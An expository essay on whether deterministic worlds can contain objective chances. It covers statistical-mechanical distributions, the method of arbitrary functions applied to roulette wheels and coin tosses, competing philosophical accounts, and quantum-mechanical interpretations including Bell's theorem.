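We can't justify the uniform distribution just by saying, as Laplace might have, that we have no reason to expect one microstate more than another. Ismael illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides up to 2 cm long. If all lengths are equally probable, half of the cubes will have sides shorter than 1 cm. But the faces have areas up to 4 square centimetres, and if all areas are equally probable, only a quarter of the cubes will have faces smaller than 1 square centimetre. These are the same cubes, so at most one answer can be right. The correct answer depends on what the factory actually produces.

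A distribution over microstates must likewise be uniform in some particular quantities, and Albert and Loewer use position and momentum. Ismael treats this choice as a hypothesis about the world, which physicists test by comparing its predictions with how large collections of systems behave. In *Determinism and Chance*, Loewer also rejects the appeal to ignorance. If ignorance determined the distribution, the distribution would be the same whatever the universe was like. It would then be overwhelmingly probable that entropy never falls, even in a world where entropy had fallen throughout history. The best system of such a world would contain different probabilities, which seems right.

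Observation can't single out one exact distribution. The microstates from which ice grows in warm water take up so little volume that many smooth but slightly uneven distributions give nearly the same predictions as the uniform one. On the best-system theory, the uniform distribution belongs to the best system because it is simplest. Loewer adds that it may fit the laws of motion unusually well. In Newtonian physics, for example, a set of microstates keeps the same volume as it changes over time, so a distribution that is uniform by volume suits those laws. What counts as simple still depends on which quantities we use, a weakness that Meacham's "schmass" exposed. But if several distributions were equally good, the chance of heads would be only slightly indefinite, perhaps in some distant decimal place.

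Loewer recognises that some people will doubt that a distribution over starting conditions can be a law. A pattern that recurs throughout the universe seems to need an explanation, and it seems odd to offer the pattern itself as one. Hoefer partly agrees, conceding that chances that consist in patterns of events do not, in the deepest sense, explain those events. That concession supports Emery's doubt about Humean chances, and it weakens Loewer's complaint that degrees of belief can't explain why ice melts.

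On the alternative view, chances are basic features of the world that help to produce events. Hoefer (2016) argues in *Objective chance* that nobody has explained what a claim about such a chance means. A basic chance of 0.4 doesn't guarantee that an outcome will happen in about 40% of a long series of trials, because any frequency is possible. We can say only that a frequency near 40% is very probable, which is another claim about chance. For Hoefer, this view can explain claims about chance only by making more of them, whereas a chance that consists in a pattern of events has a clear meaning from the start.

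### One distribution for coins and trains?

The package is extremely ambitious. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* (Ismael 2011) quotes Albert's claim that the distribution determines, in principle, the answer to every question about what is likely, including the chance that a coin lands heads. Yet nobody could calculate that chance from the starting microstates of the universe, because they would first have to find those that lead to a person with a coin in their hand.

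For coins, there is an indirect reason to expect the probabilities derived from physics to match the actual frequencies. Small changes in speed and spin change the result, so the conditions that lead to heads and to tails are finely mixed, and almost any smooth probability distribution over those conditions gives each result a probability of about half. This reasoning doesn't apply to trains. Hoefer thinks a calculation from physics could give the 09:37 train a probability of about 0.3 of being late on most mornings, even if it is late on only about 15% of mornings over its whole history. The chances in physics belong to the best system because they fit microscopic events throughout the universe, and one railway line is too small a part of history to affect them.

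Hoefer thinks passengers should then trust the 15% figure, since it will lead to smaller errors. He usually prefers the more specific chance. For example, a woman who knows that breast-feeding affects the risk of breast cancer should use the figure for women with her history, not the figure for all women of her age. But he denies that a chance from physics automatically takes priority over one from everyday patterns.

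Loewer could reply that the package makes such a mismatch almost impossible. If the train independently had a 30% chance of being late each morning, we would expect about 300 late arrivals in 1,000 mornings, and 150 would be more than ten standard deviations below that. Such a record would be good reason to suspect that the 30% was miscalculated. Hoefer's case is still possible, though, and it shows how the two theories differ. Loewer's keeps chances consistent by deriving them all from one source. Because Hoefer's allows many sources, its chances stay close to the frequencies people rely on, but it needs a way to choose between chances that conflict.

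### A chance for the beginning of the universe

A further difficulty is that the package puts a probability distribution over possible initial states of the universe. By Schaffer's link between chance and time, only future outcomes have nontrivial chances, but the initial state was never in the future. It also occurred only once, so there are no repeated beginnings whose frequencies the distribution could match.

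The best-system theory has a good account of frequencies, because it includes the distribution for what it implies about billions of gases, ice cubes and coins. Nobody needs to imagine the universe starting repeatedly. Defenders of chance under determinism generally give up the link between chance and time. Briggs accepts that deterministic chances are not tied to times and so don't exactly satisfy some of the principles that Lewis and his followers proposed.

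Hoefer argues that this is no great loss. Suppose someone tossed a fair coin yesterday and wrote the result on a slip of paper. Someone who hasn't seen the slip should still be 50% confident of heads, and could reasonably bet on either side. Lewis would say that the chance of heads is now 1 or 0, and that this person should use the chance heads had before the toss. Hoefer finds it simpler to say that the toss has a chance of one half and always will, and that anyone who reads the slip has better evidence to go on than the chance. This works well for bets, but it gives up the idea that chance concerns what is not yet settled, which many people find as obvious as the connection between chance and credence.

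Heather Demarest proposes instead, in *The Universe Had One Chance* (2016), that a deterministic world can contain one chance event, the selection of its initial state, and that all its other probabilities derive from it. Determinism requires only that earlier states fix later ones, and no earlier state fixed the first. There was also no past to rule out any initial state, so Lewis's and Schaffer's arguments about history don't apply to this event. The proposal also seems open to people who think that laws and chances produce events, although Loewer held that only a theory like Lewis's could allow chance in a deterministic world.

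But Demarest concedes a good deal to Lewis. If the only chance event was at the beginning, nothing chancy happens when someone tosses a coin today. The probability of one half measures how much of the initial chance went to states that lead to this situation and then to heads. Lewis could agree that this number is useful and still call it counterfeit as a chance of heads now. Hoefer's question about basic chances is especially hard to answer for an event that happens only once, since we can't point to a typical frequency.

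Eddy Keming Chen, in *Quantum Mechanics in a Time-Asymmetric Universe* (2021), proposes removing the distribution over initial states. In quantum mechanics, a wave function usually represents the state of a system, so a quantum version of Albert's package needs a distribution over all the initial wave functions compatible with the low-entropy macrostate. Physicists often summarise such a distribution in another mathematical object, a density matrix. Chen suggests that a density matrix is the actual state of the universe rather than just a summary, and that a simple law specifies which one the universe began with.

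If Chen is right, the laws permit only one initial quantum state, so we need not ask how probable it was or why one distribution over such states is better than another. The probability that ice melts would then come from the same source as the probabilities of quantum measurement outcomes. On some versions of quantum mechanics, that source is an indeterministic law, and Lewis could accept the resulting chances without changing his mind about determinism. On the deterministic versions, the dispute about chance would become a dispute about what quantum probabilities are when the laws fix everything that happens.

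## How does a deterministic coin or roulette wheel produce stable frequencies?

We can study a coin or a roulette wheel from the moment it starts to move, without calculating its chances from the initial state of the universe, which nobody can do. In the late nineteenth century, Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré noticed that some devices turn almost any smooth probability distribution over their starting conditions into nearly the same probabilities for their results. Eberhard Hopf developed the mathematics in the 1930s. Philosophers call this the method of arbitrary functions, because the distribution over starting conditions can be almost any smooth function.

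### A wheel with 36 pockets

Gallow illustrates the method with a simplified roulette wheel. It has 36 equal pockets, alternately black and red, so each pocket spans 10 degrees. A fixed pointer begins at the near edge of a black pocket. The croupier gives the wheel a starting speed of V degrees per second, and friction slows it at a constant rate d. The wheel stops after V/d seconds. Its average speed is V/2, so it turns through V²/(2d) degrees. Black wins if this total is between 0 and 10 degrees, red wins if it is between 10 and 20, and the winning colour keeps alternating every 10 degrees.

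Suppose the wheel starts at 400 degrees per second and slows by 20 degrees per second every second. It turns for 20 seconds and covers 4,000 degrees, or just over eleven full turns, which brings the pointer to the near edge of a black pocket. A starting speed of 400.5 would add 10 degrees and bring the pointer to the next red pocket. So starting speeds from 400 to 400.5 lead to black, those from 400.5 to 401 lead to red, and so on in narrow strips. The strips narrow gradually as the speed rises, from about 0.67 wide near a speed of 300 to 0.4 near 500.

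We can draw a probability distribution over starting speeds as a curve. The area under the curve above any range of speeds is the probability of a speed in that range. For example, a croupier's speeds might follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 400, with a standard deviation of 20. About two thirds of the spins then start between 380 and 420, a range that contains about 80 strips. The exact shape of the curve has very little effect on the probability of black, as long as the curve has a single peak that is not too high.

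To see why, call the height of the peak h, and suppose for simplicity that all the strips have the same width, w. No strip can have a probability greater than w × h. Going from left to right, the probabilities of the strips rise to a maximum and then fall. Now match each black strip with the red strip beside it, on the side nearer the most probable strip. The red strip is at least as probable as the black one. At most one black strip is left without a red partner of its own, since this can happen only around the maximum. So black can be more probable than red by no more than the probability of a single strip. The same argument with the colours exchanged limits how much more probable red can be:

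|P(black) − P(red)| ≤ w × h

The strips near 400 are 0.5 wide and the bell curve peaks at a height of about 0.02, so the probabilities of black and red differ by at most about 0.01. The probability of black is therefore between about 0.495 and 0.505. Neighbouring strips differ in width by only about one part in 800, which is too little to affect this result.

A stronger croupier's curve might be centred on 420, and a tired one's might be lopsided. If the peak is no higher, the probability of black is still within about 0.005 of one half. If the spins in a series don't affect one another, a smooth distribution over all their starting speeds together makes the results almost independent. The law of large numbers then makes it very probable that about half of a long series will be black.

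### Distributions that break the result

The word "arbitrary" is an exaggeration, because some distributions give very different probabilities. For example, a croupier with extraordinary control might produce speeds that follow a bell curve centred on 400.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nearly all these speeds fall within one black strip, so the probability of black is about 99%. The curve has a single peak, but the peak is so high that w × h is about 2, which makes the bound uninformative.

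Gallow's example is a widely spread curve with spikes above the black strips. We can make one by raising the original bell curve by 90% above every black strip and lowering it by 90% above every red strip. The probability of black is then about 95%, although the speeds vary as much as before.

Mathematicians have avoided such cases by taking limits. Poincaré let the number of pockets grow without end, Hopf let the friction shrink towards zero, and others let the starting speed increase forever. In each limit, the strips become much narrower than any spikes in the curve, and the probability of black approaches one half. Gallow doubts that these limits explain anything about real wheels, which have a fixed number of pockets, turn slowly, and would vaporise before indicating a colour if spun at close to the speed of light.

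Strevens's *Probability Out Of Determinism* describes the wheel's relevant properties without using limits. The wheel is microconstant, which means that in any small but not too small range of starting speeds, the same proportion leads to black. Strevens calls this proportion the strike ratio. If one third of the sections were red and two thirds black, evenly spread around the wheel, the strike ratio for red would be one third. The distribution of starting speeds must also be macroperiodic, meaning roughly even across each small range. These two conditions make the probability of a colour approximately equal to its strike ratio. They exclude both the spiky curve and the croupier with extraordinary control.

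### The coin

The mathematician Joseph Keller applied the same reasoning to coins in 1986. He assumed a coin that has no thickness, turns end over end at a constant rate, and lands without bouncing. A coin that leaves the hand with upward speed U and returns to the same height is in the air for 2U/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it spins at A degrees per second, it turns through 2AU/g degrees. A coin that starts tails up lands heads if this angle is between 90 and 270 degrees, tails if it is between 270 and 450, and so on.

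A coin tossed upwards at 2.45 metres per second is in the air for half a second. At 20 turns per second it makes ten full turns and lands with the same side up as when it started. The same happens at any rate between 19.5 and 20.5 turns per second, but from 20.5 to 21.5 it lands on the other side. If the spin varied by several turns per second from toss to toss, it would cross several of these ranges. With the spin fixed at 20 turns per second, a change of just over 2.5% in the upward speed would also change the result.

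The strips become finer as the coin goes higher and spins faster. Mahadevan and Yong, in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, note that Keller's coin becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin. A weak toss may not turn the coin over, in which case it lands with the same side up as it started. The method therefore supports a probability of about one half for vigorous tosses, but not for every toss.

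Engineers at Harvard built Diaconis a coin-tossing machine, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004). The machine makes the coin's starting conditions so similar that the results no longer vary and the method no longer applies. This shows that the variation in ordinary tosses comes mainly from the hand, not from the flight of the coin.

### A small bias towards the starting side

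Keller's model leaves out wobble. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery added it in 2007 and predicted that coins flipped by people would land on the side they started on about 51% of the time. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the geometry with an imaginary arrow at right angles to the coin's face. As the coin wobbles, the arrow traces a circle, and most of this circle usually lies in the half of space where the arrow began. So the starting side faces up for more than half of the flight. The bias disappears only if the coin turns perfectly end over end. At the other extreme, a coin can wobble like a Frisbee without ever turning over, even though it looks as if it is flipping.

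The prediction rested on only 27 tosses, recorded with a high-speed camera to measure how much people's coins wobble. Diaconis nevertheless told Science News that "you can't toss a coin fairly", however vigorously you throw it. A later series of 40,000 tosses gave an unclear result. One person's coins landed the same way up as they started in 10,231 of 20,000 tosses, but another's in only 10,014 of 20,000.

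*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger test, in which 48 people tossed coins of 44 kinds a total of 350,757 times. In each series of about 100 tosses, they chose the first starting side at random and began each later toss with whichever side had just landed up. They caught the coin in the hand, repeated any toss they failed to catch, and filmed themselves.

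The coins landed on the side they started on 178,079 times (50.8%). The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value given the data and the statistical model, was 50.6% to 50.9%. Heads came up 50.0% of the time (95% credible interval 49.8% to 50.2%). Bartoš and colleagues found no sign that some kinds of coin favoured heads more than others.

The bias varied much more between people than between coins. Individual tossers' coins landed on the starting side between 48.7% and 60.1% of the time, although leaving out the four people with the highest rates reduced the overall rate only to 50.6%. The bias also shrank as people tossed more coins, perhaps because practice made them wobble the coins less, and about 10,000 tosses might be enough to remove nearly all of it. The experiment's main weakness is that the tossers knew what result to expect. Bartoš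 and colleagues found nothing suspicious in the videos and thought it unlikely that people had influenced their tosses, but they could not rule it out.

A coin whose starting side is random lands heads half the time for almost anyone who tosses vigorously. The 50.8% same-side rate depends on how much people make coins wobble, which differs from person to person and changes with practice, so the laws of motion alone don't determine it. The method of arbitrary functions can therefore explain the one half for almost any distribution of starting conditions, but explaining the size of the same-side bias requires information about that distribution.

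### Counting the possible starting conditions

Even the probability of one half depends on some distribution over starting speeds. An incompatibilist can accept all the mathematics and insist that in a deterministic world the only genuine chance distribution gives probability 1 to the actual starting speed, so the pointer's final colour also has a chance of 1. A compatibilist needs another source for the distribution, and it can't be the kind of chance the method is supposed to explain. Loewer thinks the distribution is itself a law, while others have tried to do without such a law.

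Rosenthal (2012), in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, defines the probability of an outcome as the proportion of possible starting states that lead to it, as long as that proportion is about the same in every region of the state space that is not too small. This resembles Laplace's rule, but it counts states instead of faces, so it can give a loaded die unequal probabilities. It also doesn't rest on ignorance. Rosenthal accepts that a wheel seems random to us partly because we can't control it finely enough, but holds that the values of the probabilities come entirely from the wheel's physics.

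One difficulty is that the proportion of states leading to black depends on how we measure the states. If we invented a scale of speed on which every black strip was nine times as wide as the red strip beside it, 90% of the states would lead to black. Gallow replies that only fairly natural quantities, such as ordinary speed, can appear in correct equations of motion. The difficulty is also smaller here than it was for van Fraassen's cubes, where switching from length to area halved the probability. Switching from a wheel's speed to its energy stretches neighbouring strips by almost the same factor, so the proportion in any small region hardly changes. Only a scale that varies as finely as the colours do can change it much.

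The choice of possible states can still matter, as it does for a coin thick enough to land on its edge. The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have worked out in his head that a coin's thickness must be 0.354 times its diameter for it to land on its edge a third of the time. Mahadevan and Yong think he assumed that all orientations in space were equally probable. A coin spinning end over end can't reach most of those orientations, and the correct ratio for it is about 0.577. Rosenthal can accommodate this by counting only the states that a particular kind of toss allows, but the count then depends on describing the toss correctly.

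A more serious problem is that we can't learn which states actually occur by counting possible ones. In a deterministic world, every croupier in history might happen to spin the wheel at speeds that lead to black. Red would then never win, even though half of the possible speeds lead to it. Rosenthal holds that the proportions explain the frequencies we observe, but they can do this only if actual speeds are spread fairly evenly over neighbouring strips. If we say that they very probably are, we are using probability to explain probability. Wolfgang Schwarz similarly asks what the measure over starting conditions in Strevens's earlier work is supposed to represent.

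Rosenthal's probabilities are objective, and their definition isn't circular once we fix the states and how to measure them. But we can't use them to explain actual frequencies without also assuming something about which states occur.

### Frequencies of starting conditions

Strevens explains the stable frequencies using objective facts that are not themselves probabilities. The actual speeds of many spins have a distribution, and if it is roughly even over small ranges, the frequency of each outcome will be close to its strike ratio, which is the proportion of speeds within any small range that produce it.

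This might seem no better than equating the probability of black with its frequency, a view Strevens rejects. He describes an urn in which half the balls are red and half are white. People draw from it 10,000 times in the history of a universe, and by a fluke 90% of the balls they draw are red. He also imagines a nation in which 20 of the 200 presidents are called James. If probabilities were simply frequencies, red would have a probability of 90% and a president would have a 10% probability of being called James, even though neither figure reflects how any process works.

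Strevens identifies such accidents by asking what would happen in other circumstances. If people drew another 500 balls from the urn, they would probably get about 50% red, not 90%. A new two-cent coin, or a coin with a different portrait, would probably land heads about half the time over many tosses. Strevens wants the probabilities to come from the physical facts that make such claims true. The laws of motion can support these claims because they also apply to tosses and coins that never exist. If the speeds at which croupiers spin the wheel are spread roughly evenly within small ranges, the same speeds would have produced about one third red on a wheel with one third of its sections red.

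This explanation is informative, though a critic may complain that it assumes what it has to explain. If the actual speeds fall about equally often in neighbouring black and red strips, it follows by arithmetic that about half of the spins are black. But an even spread of speeds also implies the frequencies of colours on wheels with other patterns, and it can hold at many different scales. The explanation doesn't explain why people's hands produce such smooth distributions.

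When Strevens says that further draws or tosses would "probably" give a certain result, he means that they give it in nearly all of the most similar possible worlds. If he meant that the result had a high physical probability, his definition of physical probability would be circular. His reading requires a measure of "nearly all", and Strevens accepts that this measure must not itself be a physical probability. His account therefore still needs a measure, although the use of frequencies makes it depend less on it.

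In *Mechanistic probability*, Abrams (2012) also combines the causal structure of a device with frequencies in the actual world, and argues that the resulting probabilities help to explain why other frequencies are stable. But the account doesn't give chances for single events, which Abrams considers an advantage. Someone could therefore accept Abrams's account and still agree with Lewis about single events.

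### Reasonable credences

The statistician Leonard Savage interpreted the distributions as people's degrees of belief. Suppose one gambler expects the wheel to start at about 380 degrees per second and another expects about 420, and each has a bell-shaped credence distribution with a standard deviation of 20. They disagree strongly about the speed, but their credences in black differ by no more than about 0.01. On Savage's view, the apparent objectivity of the one-half probability is this wide agreement among people with different opinions.

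Gallow finds three problems with this. Some people may have spiky credences, and may even be reasonable to have them, if they have evidence about the speed. Others may not know how the wheel works, so their credence in black need not match their credence in the speeds that lead to black. And most people have no opinion about the starting speed at all.

Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, develops Savage's suggestion into a concept of chance compatible with deterministic laws. The distribution represents the credences about starting conditions that would be reasonable for someone who knew the correct dynamics (the equations that lead from starting conditions to results). The dynamics then turn these credences into a probability for each result, which Myrvold calls an epistemic chance. It differs from pure chance in Lewis's sense because it depends on what a person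 with limited knowledge could reasonably believe. Unlike a pure credence, it also depends on the physical dynamics, so people can be wrong about it.

Gallow thinks Myrvold's version allows too much evidence. Someone with a good tip that black will win can reasonably expect a speed in one of the black strips, so their distribution will have spikes. But a tip does not change the chance of black. Gallow therefore uses reasonable initial credences, the credences it would be reasonable to have before getting any evidence. On this account, the chance of an outcome, relative to some correct and microconstant dynamics, is the reasonable initial credence, given those dynamics, that the starting conditions lead to that outcome.

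This requires spiky initial credences to be unreasonable. Gallow is inclined to treat that as a basic fact about rationality, but also offers a principle that would support it. The principle says that people shouldn't strongly favour one possibility over a very similar one without evidence that distinguishes them. It is weaker than Laplace's rule, because it allows much more confidence in speeds near 400 than in speeds near 300, and forbids only a large difference in confidence between speeds as close as 400.2 and 400.7. There may be no exact fact about which initial credences are reasonable, so the chance of heads may not be exact either. It can still be definitely closer to 0.5 than to 0.6.

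Gallow's chances are objective in the sense that they don't depend on anyone's actual opinion. Loading a die changes them by changing its dynamics. But they aren't objective by Emery's strict standard, because they depend partly on what it is rational to believe. Gallow's definition isn't circular, but it assumes a standard of reasonable belief that some philosophers will reject. In *The Method of Arbitrary Functions*, de Canson argues that neither frequencies nor credences can turn the method into an account of objective probability for coin tosses or statistical mechanics.

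### A version of the Principal Principle

An advantage of Gallow's account is that it explains why chances should guide belief. The explanation for a coin goes as follows:

1. By Gallow's definition, the claim that the chance of heads is x means that certain dynamics are correct and that the reasonable initial credence in the heads-producing starting conditions, given those dynamics, is x.
2. Given the dynamics, the coin lands heads if and only if it has one of those starting conditions. So the reasonable initial credence in heads, given the dynamics, is also x.
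3. Suppose a reasonable person with no other evidence learns that the dynamics are correct, and that the reasonable initial credence in heads given them is x. Their credence in heads should be x.
4. Admissible evidence is evidence that makes no further difference to a reasonable person's credence in heads once they know these two things.
5. So someone who knows that the chance of heads is x, and whose other evidence is all admissible, should have a credence of x in heads.

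Step 2 follows from the mathematics of probability, and step 4 is a definition. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 3, the principle that people's credences should match what they know to be reasonable. Some philosophers deny that beliefs about rationality must control other beliefs in this way, but the principle is hard to reject for someone who has no other evidence. Gallow also extends the result to people who know the chance of heads without knowing the dynamics behind it. The extension needs a further assumption about cases where different dynamics give the same chance, and Gallow proves the extended result only for finitely many possible chances.

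Lewis treated the exact past as admissible, whereas Gallow's definition excludes information that the coin's speed and spin lie in a particular heads-producing strip. There is a reason for this exclusion besides preserving chances between 0 and 1. The chance is an average over possible starting conditions, so it becomes a poor guide for someone who knows which of those conditions hold. Someone who watches Diaconis's machine launch a coin that starts heads up should be nearly certain of heads. Gallow holds that the coin still has a one-half chance of heads relative to Keller's dynamics, but that this person should no longer rely on it.

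An outcome can have several chances on this account, one for each correct description of its dynamics. Gallow gives the example of a slot machine that produces numbers between 0 and 1 by a fixed rule, starting from a number called the seed. It pays out when the number it produces falls in a range one thousandth wide. The casino's owners picked six seeds at random and rolled a die to choose one. Only the third seed will make the machine pay out on the 300th pull. A smooth distribution over all possible seeds gives that payout a probability of about 1/1000, but a smooth distribution over the ways of rolling the die gives it 1/6.

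Anyone who knows the whole story should use 1/6. With 6,000 machines like this, they should expect about 1,000 payouts, not six. The chance with the earlier starting conditions does not always take priority. The owners rolled the die before the machine started, but if we go back further and include the random choice of the six seeds, the probability is 1/1000 again. Gallow's explanation is that the information that exactly one of the six seeds leads to a payout is inadmissible for both 1/1000 chances, because it reveals something about the seeds. It reveals nothing about how the die will land, so it is admissible for the 1/6 chance.

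### Can credences explain frequencies?

Loewer's objection to counterfeit chance seems to apply here too, since nobody's credence makes a wheel stop on black. Gallow agrees, and says that the dynamics explain the frequency, while the fact about reasonable credence shows only that the frequency was to be expected. Similarly, the shape of a bowl explains why a marble comes to rest at the bottom, even if we don't know where the marble started. On one traditional view, a good explanation must logically entail what it explains, but the rules of logic don't cause the event. Gallow thinks facts about reasonable credence play the same role as those rules in explaining why a fair coin lands heads between 470 and 530 times in 1,000 tosses.

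The comparison with the marble is only partly convincing. The marble reaches the bottom from every starting point in the bowl, but the wheel's dynamics allow 1,000 blacks in a row. Whether that happens depends on the actual starting speeds, which reasonable credence doesn't affect. Gallow replies that no theory should let a chance of one half guarantee a frequency close to one half, because improbable series are possible. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a guarantee, but Strevens explains more completely why the actual frequency was close to one half, because he includes how the actual speeds were spread.

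The two approaches differ more clearly over the same-side bias. Someone with no evidence about human hands has no reason to expect a bias of 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.1 or 5, since each corresponds to a different amount of wobble. So Gallow's account seems to give only a wide range for the chance of landing on the starting side, unless we know the dynamics of the hand as well as those of the coin. An account based on frequencies can use the wobbles that people actually produce, but then the chance depends on whose tosses we include and whether we count the first thousand or the ten-thousandth. Lewis called such probabilities counterfeit because of this kind of dependence on description.

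## Does quantum mechanics settle the question?

The coins and wheels discussed so far obey Newton's laws, but these are not the basic laws of our world. Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict how atoms and light behave, and most of its predictions are probabilities. Many people conclude that the world is indeterministic. If they are right, the coin's probability of one half might be an objective chance even on Lewis's view.

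The basic equation of quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation, contains no probabilities. It fixes how a system's wave function, which physicists use to describe the system, changes over time. If a radium atom sits beside a Geiger counter, which clicks when it detects radiation, the equation implies that the atom's wave function gradually becomes a combination of "decayed" and "not decayed", and the counter's becomes a combination of "clicked" and "silent". Yet anyone who checks the counter finds that it has either clicked or stayed silent. Textbooks therefore add that a measurement makes the wave function collapse at random into one of the possibilities. The Born rule gives the probability of each possibility as the square of the size of its part of the wave function. For a radium atom decaying within 1,600 years, this probability is one half.

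In the textbook or "Copenhagen" version of quantum mechanics, indeterminism enters only with the collapse of the wave function. In *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, Loewer remarks that people who accept this version tend to treat collapse as a tool for making predictions, because it is hard to believe that a fundamental law could mention measurement. Whether the world is deterministic therefore depends on what physically happens during a measurement.

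### Three theories of radioactive decay

Collapse theories treat collapse as a physical process that needs no measurement. The best known is GRW, named after the physicists Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber. In GRW, the wave function usually follows the Schrödinger equation, but at any moment there is a small chance that it will collapse into a much narrower one. This hardly ever happens to a single particle. But a Geiger counter has so many particles that one of them collapses almost immediately, and the whole counter then settles into "clicked" or "silent". The radium atom's probability of one half is a chance in Lewis's full sense in GRW, because the past and the laws leave both results open.

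Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm proposed in 1952, is deterministic. Particles always have exact positions, and the wave function, which never collapses, determines how they move. Two radium atoms with the same wave function can decay centuries apart because their particles start in different places. The theory adds a probability distribution over these starting positions, given by the square of the size of the wave function. Loewer notes that with this distribution, the theory yields the predictions of standard quantum mechanics. A radium atom's probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years means that, by this measure, half of the possible starting positions lead to decay in that time. By Lewis's thesis, each atom's chance of decaying in that time is either 1 or 0.

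Bohmian mechanics is awkward for Lewis, who used radioactive decay as a standard example of chance. In 1980 he offered it as a substitute for readers who doubted that anyone could be sure a coin had a chance of exactly 50%. He also did not want counterfeit chances in a theory of decay, but a Bohmian world would have no other kind. His complaint that counterfeit chances vary with what people can feasibly find out would have less force there. If starting positions follow the Bohmian distribution, no measurement can reveal them precisely enough to improve on the quantum probabilities, however good the instruments are.

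Loewer counts the Bohmian distribution as a law because other laws depend on it, which is also why he counts the distribution in statistical mechanics as one. Given the Bohmian distribution, nobody can send a signal faster than light, but some other distributions would allow it. An incompatibilist could still refuse to call its probabilities chances, but this is harder to defend than it is for coins, since these are the probabilities that made physicists take chance seriously.

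In the many-worlds theory, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both parts of the wave function are equally real, and there are no collapses or extra particle positions. The world therefore comes to have a branch where the counter has clicked and another where it is silent, with a copy of the observer in each. The theory is deterministic, and every result with a probability above zero occurs in some branch. By Lewis's thesis, the chance that both kinds of branch will exist is 1. It is then unclear what has a probability of one half, because someone who knew everything about the future branches would have nothing left to be unsure about.

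Lev Vaidman's "sleeping pill" experiment, in *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory*, is meant to give such a person something to be unsure about. An experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and assistants carry the sleeper to one room if the atom decays and to an identical room if it doesn't. Both copies wake up not knowing which room they are in. Lewis's Principal Principle does not cover this kind of uncertainty. Lewis recognised that people can know what their world is like without knowing who or where they are in it, but he set that complication aside.

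Not knowing which room one is in also doesn't determine the right probabilities. If the experiment lasts 800 years instead of 1,600, the Born rule gives decay a probability of about 29%, but there are still two rooms. A defender of many worlds still has to explain why the person who wakes up should be 29% confident of being in the "decayed" room, rather than 50%.

Physicists disagree about which account is correct. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 poll of 1,675 people, mostly reached through the American Physical Society and its magazine. Copenhagen received 35.7% of the votes. Many worlds received 11%, less than either "other" or "no opinion". The poll was open to anyone online, so it may not represent physicists in general. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) reports that 28% of 81 voters at a conference on black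 holes chose Copenhagen, 11% many worlds, 7% collapse theories and 4% Bohmian mechanics, while 33% had no opinion. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025), however, describes a 2025 poll in which Bohmian mechanics received 23%, though that poll had only 30 answers.

There is little sign of growing agreement on how to interpret quantum mechanics. *Has Anything Changed?* (2025) revisits a 1997 poll in which the Copenhagen interpretation was already ahead, with 27% of 48 participants. A vote for Copenhagen also doesn't clearly support indeterminism if its supporters regard collapse as only a tool. Ismael observes in *A Modest Proposal About Chance* that physicists expect any successor to quantum mechanics to keep probabilistic laws. That expectation is compatible with determinism if a probability distribution over starting positions can be a law.

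### What does Bell's theorem exclude?

People sometimes say that a theorem John Bell proved in 1964 refutes determinism. The theorem concerns experiments in which a source sends pairs of photons to two distant laboratories. Each laboratory has a filter that the experimenter can set at different angles, and each photon either passes its filter or doesn't. For suitably prepared pairs, quantum mechanics predicts that the two photons always give the same result when their filters are at the same angle. If the angles differ by 30 degrees, 25% of the pairs give different results. If they differ by 60 degrees, 75% do.

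Suppose nothing in one laboratory can affect the other. The perfect agreement at equal angles then suggests that both photons in a pair carry the same fixed answer for every angle. If a pair's answers for 0 and 60 degrees differ, its answers must also differ either between 0 and 30 degrees or between 30 and 60. Each of these differences occurs in 25% of pairs, so the answers for 0 and 60 degrees can differ in at most 50%. Quantum mechanics predicts 75%, and experiments support quantum mechanics.

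It does not follow that the photons behave indeterministically. *Local Causality, Probability and Explanation* (Healey 2016) explains that Bell's later versions of the argument do not assume determinism. They assume that, given a good enough description of the relevant past of one measurement, information about the distant measurement does not change the probabilities of the first one's results. Deterministic theories are the special case in which these probabilities are all 0 or 1. An indeterministic theory that satisfies Bell's assumption also conflicts with the experiments.

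Bohmian mechanics avoids this conflict because it lets the setting in one laboratory instantly affect a particle in the other. The many-worlds theory avoids it because Bell assumed that each measurement has a single result, which is not true in that theory. Bell also assumed that the experimenters' choice of angles is independent of the photons' earlier state, so a theory without this independence could be both local and deterministic. The theorem therefore excludes only some deterministic theories.

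These experiments also raise a difficulty for Lewis's formulation. He spoke of the chance of an event at a time, but under relativity distant events have no single correct order in time. Healey instead defines chance at a point in space and time, based on the information that could have reached that point at or below the speed of light. Suppose that both filters are at the same angle and one photon has passed. Wherever information about this could have arrived, the chance that the other photon will pass is 1. Elsewhere it can still be one half, even at a point that some observer counts as simultaneous with one where it is 1. An incompatibilist can accept this change and still require chances to reflect everything in a point's past, but must give up the idea that an event has only one chance at a time.

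### Indeterminism without objective chance

Even if the world is indeterministic, it might not contain chances. QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics developed by Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, combines indeterminism with a view of probability like de Finetti's. *QBism and the Ithaca Desiderata* (Stacey 2018) explains that for a QBist the world is objectively and irreducibly indeterministic, but every probability value belongs to the person who assigns it. A quantum state represents one person's expectations about what they will experience if they act on the world in various ways. The Born rule is an objective standard for how those expectations should fit together.

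If QBists are right, no atom has an objective chance of decaying, even though the past does not determine when it will decay. QBists then face the difficulty Laplace faced with roulette, since personal expectations do not make radium decay at the same steady rate in every laboratory.

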